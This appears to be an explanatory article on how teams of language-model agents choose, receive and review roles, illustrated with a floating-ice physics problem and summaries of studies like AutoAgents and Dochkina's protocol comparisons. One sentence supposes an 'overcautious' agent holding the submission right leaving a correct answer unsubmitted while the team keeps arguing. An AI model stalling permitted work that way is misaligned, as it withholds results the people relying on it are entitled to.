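# Self-assigned roles in teams of language-model agents

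## Roles in a team of language-model agents

A large language model is a trained network that takes in text and writes more text in reply. Developers often set several copies of one model, or several different models, to work on the same question and let them exchange messages. Each member of the team usually has a role, which describes its expertise, what it must do and what it must leave to the others. People write most roles in advance, but in some systems the models write or choose the roles themselves after receiving the question. It is an open question whether these self-assigned roles lead to better answers than roles written by people, no roles at all, or one model working alone.

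### Agents and their instructions

In this field, an agent is a language model running with its own instructions and message history. It can send messages to other agents and sometimes use tools such as a calculator or a web search. The trained model behind an agent is called its underlying model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary computer code that assembles the model's input text, runs the tools and tracks the progress of the work.

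A team is two or more agents working on the same question, together with rules for when each agent speaks and what it reads. The agents may all share one underlying model. In that case, a team of three is three separate conversations with that model, distinguished only by the text and tools each conversation starts with.

A role enters the conversation as part of its starting text. In Claude Code, a programming assistant, users can open the files that contain this text. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Create custom subagents*, each helper agent is defined in a short text file. The file's header gives the agent's name, when to call it, the tools it may use and the underlying model to run. Everything below the header becomes the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before any message. In one sample file, for an agent that suggests improvements to code, the role text is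 two sentences long.

Information affects a model only if it is in the model's input. OpenAI's *Agent definitions*, a guide for developers, separates the conversation history, which is sent to the model, from the run context, which is available only to the surrounding code. An agent in a team can therefore take the other agents' roles into account only if the harness copies those roles into its input. Otherwise, it has to guess what the others will do when it chooses its own role.

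### A question for three agents

The example throughout is a science question. A 100-gram cube of freshwater ice floats in a straight-sided tank of salt water. The salt water has a density of 1.03 grams per cubic centimetre, and the tank's cross-section is 50 square centimetres. How much does the water level change when the ice melts?

Floating ice displaces its own weight of liquid, here 100 grams of salt water, which takes up about 97.1 cubic centimetres. When the ice melts, it becomes 100 cubic centimetres of fresh water. The extra 2.9 cubic centimetres, spread over 50 square centimetres, raise the level by about 0.6 millimetres, leaving aside small effects of temperature and mixing. Most versions of this puzzle use fresh water, where the level does not change, so a model can go wrong by repeating the well-known answer. A problem this small does not need a team, but it makes every agent's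 share of the work easy to follow.

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, share one model. A developer building a team for science questions in general might write three fixed expert roles and use them for every question. Agents that had read the question first might write roles closer to those in the right-hand column.

| Agent | Fixed expert role | Self-assigned role |
|---|---|---|
| A | Physicist | Find the volume of salt water that the floating ice displaces. Do not give a final answer. |
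| B | Chemist | Find the volume of the melted ice, and check whether mixing fresh and salt water changes the total. Do not give a final answer. |
| C | Mathematician | Turn the two volumes into a change of level, check that nobody has assumed fresh water, and submit the answer. |

The chemist in the middle column has almost nothing to do, and none of the three agents is assigned to look for the trap. The right-hand column, however, depends on how the agents first read the question. If all three mistook it for the freshwater puzzle, they would divide up the wrong problem.

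### What a role can fix

The two columns differ in more than who wrote them. "Physicist" gives an agent an identity. OpenAI's *Agents*, another of its developer pages, describes instructions as the text that tells the model who it is and how it should respond. But an identity doesn't specify which part of the work the agent should do. A chemist and a physicist given only those identities can each solve the whole ice problem, and the team then does the same work twice.

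A task is more specific than a profession. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied a team of a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer. The Planner's instructions require it to break the problem down and forbid it to state a final answer. They argue that such prohibitions are what turn a set of job descriptions into a division of labour. Agents can also be given tasks without professions. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested a team made up of a Solver, a Fact Extractor, a Skeptic and a Second Solver, which deliberately has the same job as the first. All four receive the full question.

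Identity and task are both given in prose, which a model may fail to follow (the literature calls an agent's departure from its role "role drift"), but the harness can enforce a capability. The planning agent built into Claude Code, for example, has no permission to write or edit files, regardless of its instructions. A capability may also be a document that only one agent receives, or a stronger underlying model. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of such systems, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) count both access to information and the actions open to an agent as part of its capability. If agent B were the only one with a table of seawater densities, it would have specialist information that a job title could not give it.

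Finally, a role can determine who holds a decision right, such as the right to submit the team's answer. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, an answer went to the evaluator only if the third agent approved it; otherwise the three agents worked through another round, up to a maximum of six. The code and the Reviewer's instructions together defined this right. The code looked for an approval tag in the third agent's message, and the instructions set how complete an answer had to be before it deserved approval. In the ice example, C holds the right to submit, so an overcautious C could leave the correct answer of 0.6 millimetres unsubmitted in the message history while the team kept arguing.

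Studies often change several of these at once and report the result as the effect of "roles". An agent with the title of chemist and a chemistry database may well beat an agent with neither, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the title.

### Where roles come from

In the oldest arrangement, people write the roles. The usual reference points are two systems from 2023, CAMEL and MetaGPT. In CAMEL, two agents with predefined roles work through a task by talking to each other. MetaGPT assigns its agents the jobs of a software company, from product manager to tester. Many later teams also copy human workplaces. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of agents that reason and act, list teams modelled on trading firms, law offices and hospitals, as well as general-purpose jobs such as critic and memory keeper. Fixed roles are easy to inspect and keep responsibilities clear, but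 they can leave an agent idle, as the chemist example shows.

A coordinator can write the roles instead. *HALO* (Hou, Tang and Wang, 2025) describes a system with three layers. A planning agent writes one subtask at a time, based on the results so far. A role-design agent then writes a system prompt for each agent that will work on the subtask, and those agents carry it out. The roles fit the question, but the agents that play them don't choose them. People still have to write the instructions for the planning and role-design agents.

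With self-assigned roles, the members of the team choose their own roles. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compares several protocols for doing this. Under Broadcast, all agents announce an intended role simultaneously, read one another's announcements and then make their final choice. Under Sequential, agents take turns in a fixed order, and each reads the finished work of those before it, then picks a role or sits the task out. Under Shared, all agents choose at once and see only a record of roles from previous tasks, so A, B and C could all choose buoyancy. Broadcast is the clearest case of roles settled before work begins. Sequential is a borderline case, because A and B have already done their part by the time C picks a role.

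Role assignment by a coordinator is easily confused with self-assignment. Qi and colleagues divide systems into static and dynamic role allocation, and their dynamic class includes AgentVerse, which they describe as letting agents organise their own teams. But Dochkina points out that AgentVerse keeps a central "recruiter" agent. Anyone studying whether agents are good at choosing their own roles has to treat the two arrangements separately.

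Finally, roles can emerge during the work without anyone announcing them. El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, put seven different models into a group chat, mostly to plan a fictional food-delivery app. Each agent's system prompt contained its own nickname and those of the others, but nothing about roles. Two further models labelled each message for behaviours such as taking the lead or agreeing, which gave every agent a profile. The similarity between profiles averaged 0.56, where 1 means the same mix of behaviours. The group also contained an eighth model that returned only error messages. Across 21 runs, agents reacted to its absence 13 times, and in five of those cases they took over its work or shared it out.

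El Kandoussi attributes these profiles to the group, because 64.3% of messages in the chat showed at least one of the behaviours, compared with 4.2% when each model worked alone. This difference is less striking than it looks, because an agent working alone has nobody to lead or agree with. The study measured only behaviour, so it doesn't show whether a group with more varied habits produces a better plan.

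### The case for specialisation and the first doubt about it

One argument for dividing the work is that a single conversation has limits. Qi and colleagues hold that as tasks grow, the skills they require begin to conflict inside one agent, because the instructions call for different behavior and compete for space. A separate agent can read search results or long files in its own context window, the stretch of text that a model can take in at once, and return only a summary. A second argument is that a model reviewing its own reasoning can grow more confident in a wrong answer, a failure that van Duijn and colleagues discuss under the name "degeneration of thought". Another agent that never gave that answer may dispute it.

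But C is the same network as A. If the model has learned only the freshwater answer, so have all three copies, and calling one of them an oceanographer adds no knowledge of oceanography. Qi and colleagues point out more generally that agents built on one model differ mainly in their prompts. El Kandoussi's results fit this, since the average similarity of the agents' profiles rose from 0.56 to 0.85 when the chat consisted of eight copies of one model. The analogy with human teams also fails here. People specialise because expertise takes years to acquire, whereas Dochkina notes that an agent can change its specialisation instantly.

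Defenders of roles reasonably reply that a model does not use everything it knows on every occasion. Van Duijn and colleagues recount tests of GPT-4-turbo, by now an old model, on the cooperative card game Hanabi. With added steps for reasoning about its partner and checking its own moves, it reached about half the maximum score. Without them, it made fatal errors in every trial. The network was the same both times and only the procedure changed, but a single agent can follow a procedure too. Tran and Kiela built a single-agent variant of this kind, instructing it to identify ambiguities in the question and weigh the possible readings before answering. The doubt about specialisation is therefore whether a role elicits anything that a well-instructed single agent would miss.

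### Benchmarks and equal budgets

Four tests recur in the research on this point.

- MMLU consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects.
- GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not give the answer away.
- MATH is a collection of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, each with a definite final answer.
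- The writing task based on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, calls for a short story that works in the answers to several of them, and the score is the share of correct answers that appear in the story.

Yang and colleagues ruled out multiple-choice tests in their study of how teams recover from errors, because an agent that learns its first answer was wrong can get the second right by luck. On a four-option question, a random second guess is right one time in three.

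A larger problem is that teams usually use more computation than a single agent. If three agents each write a page, a single agent allowed three pages could have tried the problem three times and taken the majority answer. Van Duijn and colleagues list this extra computation, along with the careful prompt-writing that goes into the roles, among the things that can be mistaken for a benefit of collaboration. Comparisons therefore need an equal budget, in which each system may use the same number of model calls or the same number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

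Comparisons between a team and a single agent depend on how their computing budgets are measured. Tran and Kiela give both the same number of thinking tokens, which are the tokens used for intermediate reasoning, and don't count prompts or final answers. Their team of four roles splits this budget evenly, so each member gets a quarter of the single agent's thinking tokens. A long role description doesn't count toward the budget because it is part of the prompt. Counting calls instead only partly solves this problem, since one call can be far longer than another.

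Comparisons between self-assigned and fixed roles must also account for computation, because choosing a role takes some. Dochkina counts N + 1 calls for a team of N agents with a coordinator, N under Sequential and 2N under Broadcast. The three agents in the ice example would therefore make four, three and six calls, while a team with fixed roles could finish in three. If the Broadcast team gave the better answer, the fixed-role team would need three more calls, and a single agent six in total, before anyone could credit the roles.

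## How agents propose their own roles

In the earliest well-known method, one model names the experts a question needs and then writes all their contributions in a single reply, so creating the roles takes no extra calls. Later systems gave the experts longer descriptions and separate conversations. In the newest experiments, team members pick their own roles, and the outcome depends heavily on what each agent can read when it picks.

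### One model, several experts

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models*, named their method Solo Performance Prompting. Their prompt consists of a short general instruction and two worked examples. In one, an "AI Assistant" and a "Math Expert" solve an arithmetic puzzle. In the other, the AI Assistant, a poet, a computer scientist and a ten-year-old work on a poem for a child about quantum computers. The model then receives the real question and replies in the same format. It lists the participants, and each of them offers some knowledge or suggests an approach. The AI Assistant, as leader, drafts an answer and revises it in response to the others' criticism until nobody objects.

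These participants are characters in a text that one model is writing. They are not agents, because they have no instructions or message history of their own, and the model writes each character's remarks with all the earlier remarks in its context. On the ice question, the model might list an oceanographer, whose first remark might be that seawater is denser than fresh water. The persona could help because the word "oceanographer" makes a sentence about salt a more likely continuation.

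Wang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4 with three kinds of task. The model had to fit five or ten trivia answers into a story, play Codenames, and solve logic puzzles about who lives in which house. In Codenames, a word-association game, one call gives a hint and a second call guesses the target words from it. Compared with a plain prompt, the method raised the score from 74.6% to 79.9% on the five-answer stories, from 77.0% to 84.7% on the ten-answer stories, from 75.4% to 79.0% on Codenames, and from 57.7% to 68.3% on the puzzles. GPT-3.5-turbo and a small Llama 2 model did not benefit. The Llama model often listed the participants and then stopped, as if a user were supposed to speak next. All of these models are long out of date, so the scores are not a guide to what current models gain from the method.

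The experiment was also an early test of self-chosen roles against fixed ones. A second version of the prompt allowed only two participants, "AI Assistant" and "Expert". Personas the model chose itself had a higher average score on every task, and Wang and colleagues concluded that specific personas, chosen anew for each question, work better than general ones.

Those averages are misleading, however, because half the runs included a stock system message telling the model it was an assistant that helps people find information. With that message, the fixed-persona version often stopped before reaching an answer. This happened in 37 of 50 Codenames games, which lowered its score there to 10.1%, compared with 66.0% without the message. The table below therefore uses only the runs without the message. The last column is a rough correction that assumes every stopped run scored zero and leaves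 those runs out.

| Task | Self-identified personas | Fixed "Expert" | Fixed-persona runs that stopped early | Fixed "Expert", finished runs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story with 5 trivia answers | 79.8% | 79.6% | 0 of 100 | 79.6% |
| Story with 10 trivia answers | 84.2% | 81.3% | 1 of 100 | 82.1% |
| Codenames | 75.5% | 66.0% | 4 of 50 | 71.7% |
| Logic puzzles | 70.4% | 65.3% | 15 of 200 | 70.6% |

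With this correction, the advantage of self-identified personas disappears on two of the four rows and shrinks to between two and four points on the others. The correction is approximate because the model may have stopped more often on hard cases, but it suggests that much of the published gap came from a prompt that didn't work as intended.

On the five-answer stories without the system message, the plain prompt scored 73.6%. The full method gained 6.2 points over that and the generic "Expert" version gained 6.0, so nearly all of the improvement there seems to come from staging a discussion. With ten answers, the generic version gained 4.5 points and the full method 7.4, which leaves more room for the choice of persona to matter. This is plausible because ten trivia questions cover more subjects than five. However, a single "Expert" is a weak baseline. The comparison changes the number of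 participants as well as who chose them, and it has no version in which people wrote a sensible list of specialists in advance.

### Written profiles and recruited teams

A typical persona in those runs was two words long, such as "Film Expert". In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) instead had the model write a full paragraph about the ideal person to answer each question. They showed it three example questions with descriptions, then a new question, and asked for a description in the same style. They then put this description before the question and called the model again for an answer.

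For a question about the structure of an atom, the model described a physicist who can explain protons, neutrons and electrons, the central nucleus, the shells around it and the forces involved. This profile already outlines the answer, so if the second call does better, the profile may have helped because it was a plan. The same list of points without the physicist might have done as well.

GPT-4 judged answers to 500 questions and preferred those with a profile 48.5% of the time and the ordinary ones 23% of the time. But the profiled answers were longer, averaging 138 words against 108, and model judges can rate longer answers higher even when they aren't better. A later replication, *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024), measured accuracy on reasoning benchmarks instead and found an average improvement of about 1%, too small to tell apart from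 chance (p = 0.21). Wang and colleagues also tried adding a profile to each of their personas, and on average that version did slightly worse than names alone on all their tasks. So there is little evidence that a longer role text brings out more knowledge.

Both methods use either one expert per call or one conversation for all the experts. *Multi-expert Prompting Improves Reliability, Safety, and Usefulness of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method closer to a team, in which one model writes several expert identities and answers separately as each, with no discussion between them. The model then merges the answers and picks the best of the merged and individual versions.

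In Chen, Su and colleagues (2023), *AgentVerse*, they do. A "recruiter" agent reads the goal and writes a set of expert descriptions, and each description becomes the prompt of a separate agent. The experts discuss the problem, either as equals or with one solver whose proposals the others review. They then carry out the decision, and an evaluator compares the result with the goal. If the result falls short, the evaluator's comments go back to the recruiter, which can change the team. On the ice question, an evaluator that noticed an answer of zero could point to the salt, and the recruiter could replace a general physicist with somebody who knows about seawater. (AutoAgents, from the same year, also has agents criticise the drafts before the team starts.)

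Chen and colleagues compared three arrangements: a single agent told to reason step by step, the AgentVerse procedure with one recruited expert, and the same procedure with several. With GPT-4, their scores, in that order, were 95.2, 96.0 and 95.2 on school mathematics, 59.5, 64.0 and 66.5 on logic puzzles, and 83.5, 87.2 and 89.0 on a test of short programs. More than half of the improvement on the puzzles and programs was therefore already present with one expert. With GPT-3.5, the group did worse than the single expert in mathematics and creative writing. In about a tenth of the group's mathematics errors, an agent had the right answer but gave it up after another agent argued against it.

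These results don't isolate the recruiter's contribution, because the single recruited expert had an evaluator and a chance to retry, and the step-by-step agent had neither. The same problem affects the paper's most striking result, in which a recruited team completed nine of ten tool-use tasks and a standalone agent completed three. In six of its seven failures, the standalone agent quit before meeting all the requirements, which an evaluator would catch whatever roles the experts had.

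Later systems use more elaborate methods to create and assign roles. In *RoleFlow* (2026), a planning component identifies the specialists that a task lacks, and another component writes a system prompt for each and adds it to a library. For questions that require combining several facts, the library starts with four roles and grows to about 48 during training. *ExRole* (2026) derives roles from records of how earlier teams behaved. *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) starts with a given set of roles and tests which agent performs each one best. Every agent attempts every role, all the agents score all the attempts, and the agent with the highest average score for a role is assigned to it. Three agents and three roles would require nine trial answers and 27 scores before the debate began. These trials may find the best underlying model for each role, but they use a lot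 of computation to distinguish between agents that all run the same model.

### Four protocols compared

In all these systems, something other than the agent itself writes or assigns the agent's role. Dochkina's experiments compare that arrangement with letting agents choose their own roles. They cover more than 25,000 task runs, eight models and teams of four to 256 agents. Besides the Sequential, Broadcast and Shared protocols, they include Coordinator, in which one agent assigns all the roles and the others then work in parallel. A judge model gave each result a quality score based on criteria such as completeness and relevance to the task. Scores on easy tasks were close to 1.

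| Protocol | What an agent can read when it settles its role | Quality in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | The finished work of the agents before it | 0.724 |
| Coordinator | The role that one agent has written for it | 0.640 |
| Broadcast | The roles that the others intend to take | 0.510 |
| Shared | A record of roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 |

A larger follow-up used teams of 16 on tasks with several phases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.875 with the Sequential protocol, 14% higher than the 0.767 for Coordinator. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, scored 0.829 and 0.800 with Sequential. Dochkina changed the judge model between the pilot and the follow-up, so scores are comparable only within each experiment, and the rise from 0.724 to 0.875 doesn't show that performance improved.

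The pilot ranking doesn't follow the amount of computation, measured by number of calls. Broadcast needs two calls per agent and finished near the bottom, while Sequential needs one and ranked first. Sequential's inputs are longer, though, because the last agent in a team of 16 reads the work of 15 others.

The protocols' ranking also doesn't follow the amount of freedom they give agents. Agents choose for themselves under Sequential, Broadcast and Shared, but Shared, which Dochkina describes as close to total autonomy, came last. The Coordinator protocol, which gives agents no freedom, beat two of those three. Dochkina explains the ranking by the information agents receive. Intentions can change and roles from old tasks may not fit the new one, but finished work shows an agent exactly what remains to do. Dochkina compares this to a sports draft, where each team picks knowing all the earlier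 picks.

Dochkina also writes that the choice of protocol explains 44% of the variation in quality. But 44% is how much higher the best protocol's score (0.724) is than the worst's (0.503), not a share of variance. The same paper reports a gap of 174% between its best and worst models.

### The ice question under Sequential and Shared choice

Suppose A, B and C face the ice question under the Sequential protocol. A goes first, sees only the question and decides to work out the volume of displaced salt water, which is 97.1 cubic centimetres. B reads this and takes the obvious next step, working out the volume of meltwater, which is 100 cubic centimetres. C reads both figures, divides the difference by the area of the tank and submits 0.6 millimetres. The agents choose their roles without negotiating, each based on what the others have left undone.

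The result could easily be less neat. A might solve the whole problem at once, leaving B with only checking to do, and C might sensibly abstain. A might also overlook the salt and write down 100 cubic centimetres for the displaced water. B could then catch the mistake or build on it. Working in order keeps the agents from repeating each other's work, but it also gives the first agent's reading of the question a great deal of influence.

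Under Shared, three copies of one model choose their roles at the same time. They are given the same question, and on a first task the record of earlier roles is empty. Finding the displaced volume is the natural first step, so all three may choose it. The team would then have calculated 97.1 three times without answering the question.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, calculated how likely such collisions are. If N agents choose independently among K options, with the same probabilities for each agent, the chance that all their choices differ is at most

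(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K).

For every agent to have a different role, the first can take any role, the second must avoid one, the third must avoid two, and so on. With three agents and the three roles in the ice example, the chance of this is at most 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, or about 22%. It reaches that limit only if the agents are equally likely to choose each role. Even then, there is about a 30% chance (8/27) that nobody takes C's role, which includes the right to submit the answer.

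Real preferences are less even. If each copy picks the displaced volume with probability 0.6, the meltwater with 0.3 and the final calculation with 0.1, the chance of three different roles falls to 6 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1, or about 11%. All three agents pick the same role about 24% of the time. A longer list of roles makes duplicate roles rarer but doesn't help much in answering the question. Three agents choosing evenly among ten roles will all differ 72% of the time, but the chance that they cover the three roles the problem needs is 0.6%.

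Giving copies of a model different titles may not make them act differently. Yuan and colleagues tested this in a simple game in which two agents had to pick up different balls without communicating. They called one agent Leader and the other Follower. With the randomness of the model's output turned off, the pair never finished a game, with or without the titles. Both agents reasoned their way to the same ball, noticed the collision and then switched to the same new ball. Like "Chemist" on the ice question, the title "Leader" does not assign an agent a particular part of the work.

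Their remedy was to have each agent divide the work for the whole team and then take the part that matches its own label. In the ice example, each copy would list the steps in order of calculation, and A would take the first, B the second and C the third. It helps that the agents are copies of one model, because they will tend to write the same list. Across their full set of such games, the success rate was 99.6% with this method, compared with 71.1% when each agent tried to predict what its partners would do. Balls or rooms are easier to number than the parts of an open question, though, and the method fails if the copies write different lists.

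Stronger models may be less likely to choose the same role. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told models that they were playing against copies of themselves and gave them one move, with no communication. Scores ran from −1, the worst possible result, to 1, the best, with 0 as a standard game-theoretic baseline for players who can't coordinate. In the game that rewarded different choices, several small open-weight models scored below −0.5, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. However, this game had only two players. The study left the strongest models out of its larger team games because of the cost, and most of the smaller models did badly in those games.

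Agents can still choose the same role after Broadcast's round of announcements. In the ice example, A, B and C might all announce "displaced volume" and see the clash. If they then revise at the same moment, they can all move to "meltwater", as the ball-pickers did. This may be one reason Broadcast scored low in Dochkina's pilot.

This does not always hold, however. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) had agents on a grid exchange their rankings of the available goals. When two or more agents wanted the same goal, each independently nominated a winner. With five of the seven models, the agents agreed on over 90% of these conflicts at the first attempt, and with the best model they agreed on 99.0%. A single exchange of intentions was usually enough. The grid agents had a fixed list of goals and an explicit rule for handling conflicts, while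 Dochkina's agents described their roles in free text. Broadcast teams may also have settled on sensible roles but scored badly because no agent saw the others' results before writing its own part.

A harness can forbid two agents from taking the same work. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026), programming agents claim pieces of work from a common list. The first agent to claim a piece gets it, and every agent can see who has claimed what and what the others have found. On ten long tasks in a computer terminal, two agents running Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 65 minutes and 93% accuracy, compared with 131 minutes and 82% for one agent. Removing any one of the coordination mechanisms made two agents about as slow as one. The agents divided the work through their claims, which the code enforced, so nobody had to write expert profiles.

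### Did freedom over roles cause the gain?

Dochkina's main comparison cannot establish that agents do better when they invent their own roles than when a coordinator assigns them, because Sequential and Coordinator differ in more than who writes the role. Sequential agents read earlier outputs, while Coordinator agents work in parallel without seeing any. The last of 16 agents in a sequence can correct mistakes, fill gaps and reconcile contradictions, even if somebody else wrote its role.

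A fair test would keep the order and visibility the same and change only where the roles come from. All the teams would work in sequence. One would choose its own roles, another would get them from a coordinator, and a third might have fixed roles. If the coordinator's team also reached 0.875, the freedom to choose roles would have contributed nothing to that score.

Dochkina ran one experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of role choice. Teams of eight worked either with fixed roles or with free choice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.574 with fixed roles and 0.594 with free choice, a gain of 0.02 (3.5%). GLM-5 also scored 0.574 with fixed roles but fell to 0.519 with free choice, a loss of 9.6%. In the larger experiment, Sequential led Coordinator by 0.108. The tasks and team sizes differ, so one difference can't simply be subtracted from the other, but the comparison suggests that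 role freedom is a minor factor in that lead at best.

Dochkina interprets the opposite signs as a capability threshold, with strong models organising themselves well and weaker ones needing structure. The hypothesis is reasonable, and newer models may well be further above any such threshold, but the evidence in this test comes from two models. GLM-5 is also not obviously weak elsewhere in the paper, scoring 0.579 on the hardest tasks under Sequential, against 0.594 for Claude.

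One proposed part of the threshold is an agent's ability to recognise when it has nothing to add. Claude's agents abstained voluntarily 8.6% of the time and GLM-5's only 0.8%. That fits the ice example, where a third agent with nothing to do should keep quiet. But Dochkina also writes that models below the threshold abstain too much and leave parts of a task undone, which doesn't match GLM-5's low abstention rate.

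The scores all come from synthetic tasks, and no people rated the results. Dochkina acknowledges that model judges may prefer wordy answers. That preference could favor a protocol in which each agent adds to the work of earlier agents. The tasks also had to be fairly hard for differences between protocols to appear. Teams using GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.986 on tasks from a single field, so one protocol would have almost no room to beat another on something like the ice question.

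Eight agents produced 5,006 different role names, the most quoted figure from these experiments. The agents kept almost none of these roles from one task to the next, and Dochkina concludes that a language model takes on a role in response to a task and does not hold it permanently. That conclusion, at least, seems right. In one sample of ten tasks, 16 Claude agents produced 115 different roles.

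Agents with different role names may still do the same work. For example, a buoyancy analyst, a displacement specialist and an expert on floating bodies add three names to the count even if they all do the same calculation. Teams of eight agents produced 5,006 names and teams of 64 produced 5,010, so the number of names is a poor measure of how finely a team divides a task. Finding out whether the agents did different things requires comparing their outputs. MorphAgent, a system whose agents rewrite their own profiles as they work, at least scores how much those profiles differ.

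### Differentiation without assigned roles

El Kandoussi's group-chat study examines what agents wrote, but its agents had no roles to announce. Two judge models coded 13,786 messages from 208 runs, and a behaviour counted only if both judges marked it. A person also coded 609 of the messages and agreed reasonably well with the judges. The coding is therefore fairly reliable, but limited in what it covers.

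The profiles combine five behaviours: sending a short message without content, commenting on how the conversation is going, giving a task to a named colleague, mentioning at least two specific technologies, and agreeing with somebody by name. Two agents can have very different profiles because one often writes "Got it" and the other hands out tasks, though they may have the same ideas about the food-delivery app. El Kandoussi concludes that a two-line prompt casts doubt on whether functional specialisation needs complex role descriptions, but these categories don't record who worked on payments and who worked on delivery routes.

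One of the five behaviours, mentioning two technologies, concerns content, and an agent can do it alone. It therefore partly answers the objection that an agent on its own has nobody to lead or agree with. Agents mentioned two technologies in 39% of their messages in the group and in 4% when they worked alone. The group setting evidently drew out more technical detail, although that could have come from reading other agents' technical messages and joining in.

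The study also varied the prompt. Removing the list of colleagues left the average similarity between profiles at 0.56. Removing the agent's own name raised it to 0.68, which could be due to chance. With an empty prompt, the similarity rose to 0.89, about the level of a team of copies. The seven underlying models were the same as before, so mixing models was not enough to keep the agents' behaviour distinct.

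Showing the agents real model names instead of neutral labels raised the similarity to 0.77. They all mentioned more technologies, and they led and agreed less. A developer who wants varied behaviour from a mixed team would do better to use neutral labels such as A, B and C.

These results are less encouraging for a team of copies, like the one in the ice example. The only such team in the study behaved much more uniformly, even though every copy had a name and knew about the others. It ran on Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-range model that is already dated, and it is unclear how far the result applies to newer models. Still, the result is consistent with the collisions among identical agents in the simultaneous games.

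Reactions to the failed model also depended on the prompt. El Kandoussi counted 166 across the whole study, but none in the runs with an empty prompt, where the agents had not been told who else was supposed to be there.

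## How proposed roles are reviewed and revised

A proposed role may rest on a misreading of the question, repeat another agent's work or leave a step unassigned. Some systems therefore add a role review, in which other agents criticise the proposals before the team starts. Correcting a role is easy at that point because no agent has done any work based on it.

### What a reviewer checks

Suppose A, B and C receive the ice question and draft these roles:

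- A: Find the volume of fresh water that the floating ice displaces.
- B: Find the volume of the melted ice.
- C: Work out from the mass of the cube how much water it turns into.

A reviewer could find four faults.

| Check | Fault in the draft | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Does each role fit the question? | A plans to use fresh water, but the tank holds salt water | Tell A to use a density of 1.03 |
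| Is a role missing? | Nobody turns the volumes into a change of level | Give this work to C |
| Is a role redundant? | B and C both find the volume of the meltwater | Leave it to B |
| Is each description complete? | No role says who submits the answer | Give C that right, and tell A and B not to give a final answer |

These checks differ in difficulty. Ordinary code can tell whether a required field is empty. Detecting redundancy requires comparing roles, which some systems reduce to a numerical score for distinctness. To judge fit or notice a missing role, the reviewer needs a rough idea of how to solve the problem. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the team may make the same mistakes in these judgments. If it also mistook the question for the freshwater puzzle, it would approve A's role, and the team would calculate a change of zero.

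### The AutoAgents drafting loop

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *AutoAgents*, built all four checks into a drafting stage that runs before any work on the question. (They are a different group from the one behind AgentVerse.) People wrote the roles of the three agents that take part in this stage: a Planner, an Agent Observer and a Plan Observer. The Planner drafts a team and a step-by-step plan, so the team members do not choose their own roles. For each member, the Planner writes a specification in four parts:

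- The prompt sets out the agent's expert identity. It contains a profile (an area of expertise or a job title), a goal and the constraints the agent must observe.
- The description adds detail to that identity, which helps with planning and with finding problems.
- The toolset lists the tools the agent may use, chosen from a fixed collection. Agents don't get every tool, because too many can confuse them.
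- The suggestions are advice for the task at hand, such as what output to produce, which earlier results to use and what steps to take.

For agent C in the ice example, the goal might be to find the change in level, and the constraint might be not to assume fresh water. The toolset could include a calculator, and one suggestion could be to give the answer in millimetres.

The Agent Observer then checks each specification for missing parts, compares each agent's description with the task, and finally checks the whole list for redundant or missing roles. The Planner revises the team in response. The Plan Observer checks that every step of the plan has an agent responsible for it and that the steps are enough to finish the task. The Planner then revises the plan, and the cycle repeats.

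The loop stops when the observers have no more feedback or after three rounds. A team can therefore start work while an observer still has objections, and nobody reviews the changes the Planner makes in the third round. If each step takes one model call, the drafting stage can use up to 13 calls, one for the first draft and four in each of the three rounds.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect of review with a request for a Tetris game in Python. The Planner proposed only programmers when it worked without the observers, but their feedback led it to add experts in game design, interface design and testing. The larger team looks more like the staff of a games company, but Chen and colleagues did not compare the games that the two teams would have made, and a program as small as Tetris may need only one good programmer.

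### What the drafting review added

The main test used GPT-4 on the trivia-based writing task, with 100 five-question stories and 100 ten-question stories. On the five-question stories, AutoAgents included 82.0% of the answers, compared with 74.6% for a plain prompt and 79.9% for Solo Performance Prompting, the single-reply method. On the ten-question stories, AutoAgents included 85.3%, compared with 77.0% for the plain prompt and 84.7% for Solo Performance Prompting.

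AutoAgents' lead over Solo Performance Prompting is about ten answers in 500 on the shorter stories and six in 1,000 on the longer ones. AutoAgents also used far more computation. After the drafting stage, its agents could refine each step of the plan for up to five rounds. Chen and colleagues did not give the simpler methods the same amount of computation.

On 80 open-ended questions, human raters preferred the system's answers to those from GPT-4 alone 62.5% of the time, and an automatic judge preferred them 76.3% of the time. Both figures measure the whole system, so they don't isolate the effect of the role review.

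For that, Chen and colleagues removed one component at a time and ran each version on the last 20 of the five-question stories.

| Version | Answers included |
|---|---|
| Full system | 90.0% |
| Without selective recall of earlier results | 89.0% |
| Without several agents refining a step together | 88.0% |
| Without agents refining their own work | 87.0% |
| Without the observers in the drafting stage | 87.0% |

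The drop from 90.0 to 87.0 is a difference of three answers, since the test has 20 stories with five questions each. Chen and colleagues call this a marked reduction and take it as proof that discussing the roles matters. But two equally good versions would typically differ by three or four points if each answered a separate set of 100 such questions. These versions answered the same questions, which reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

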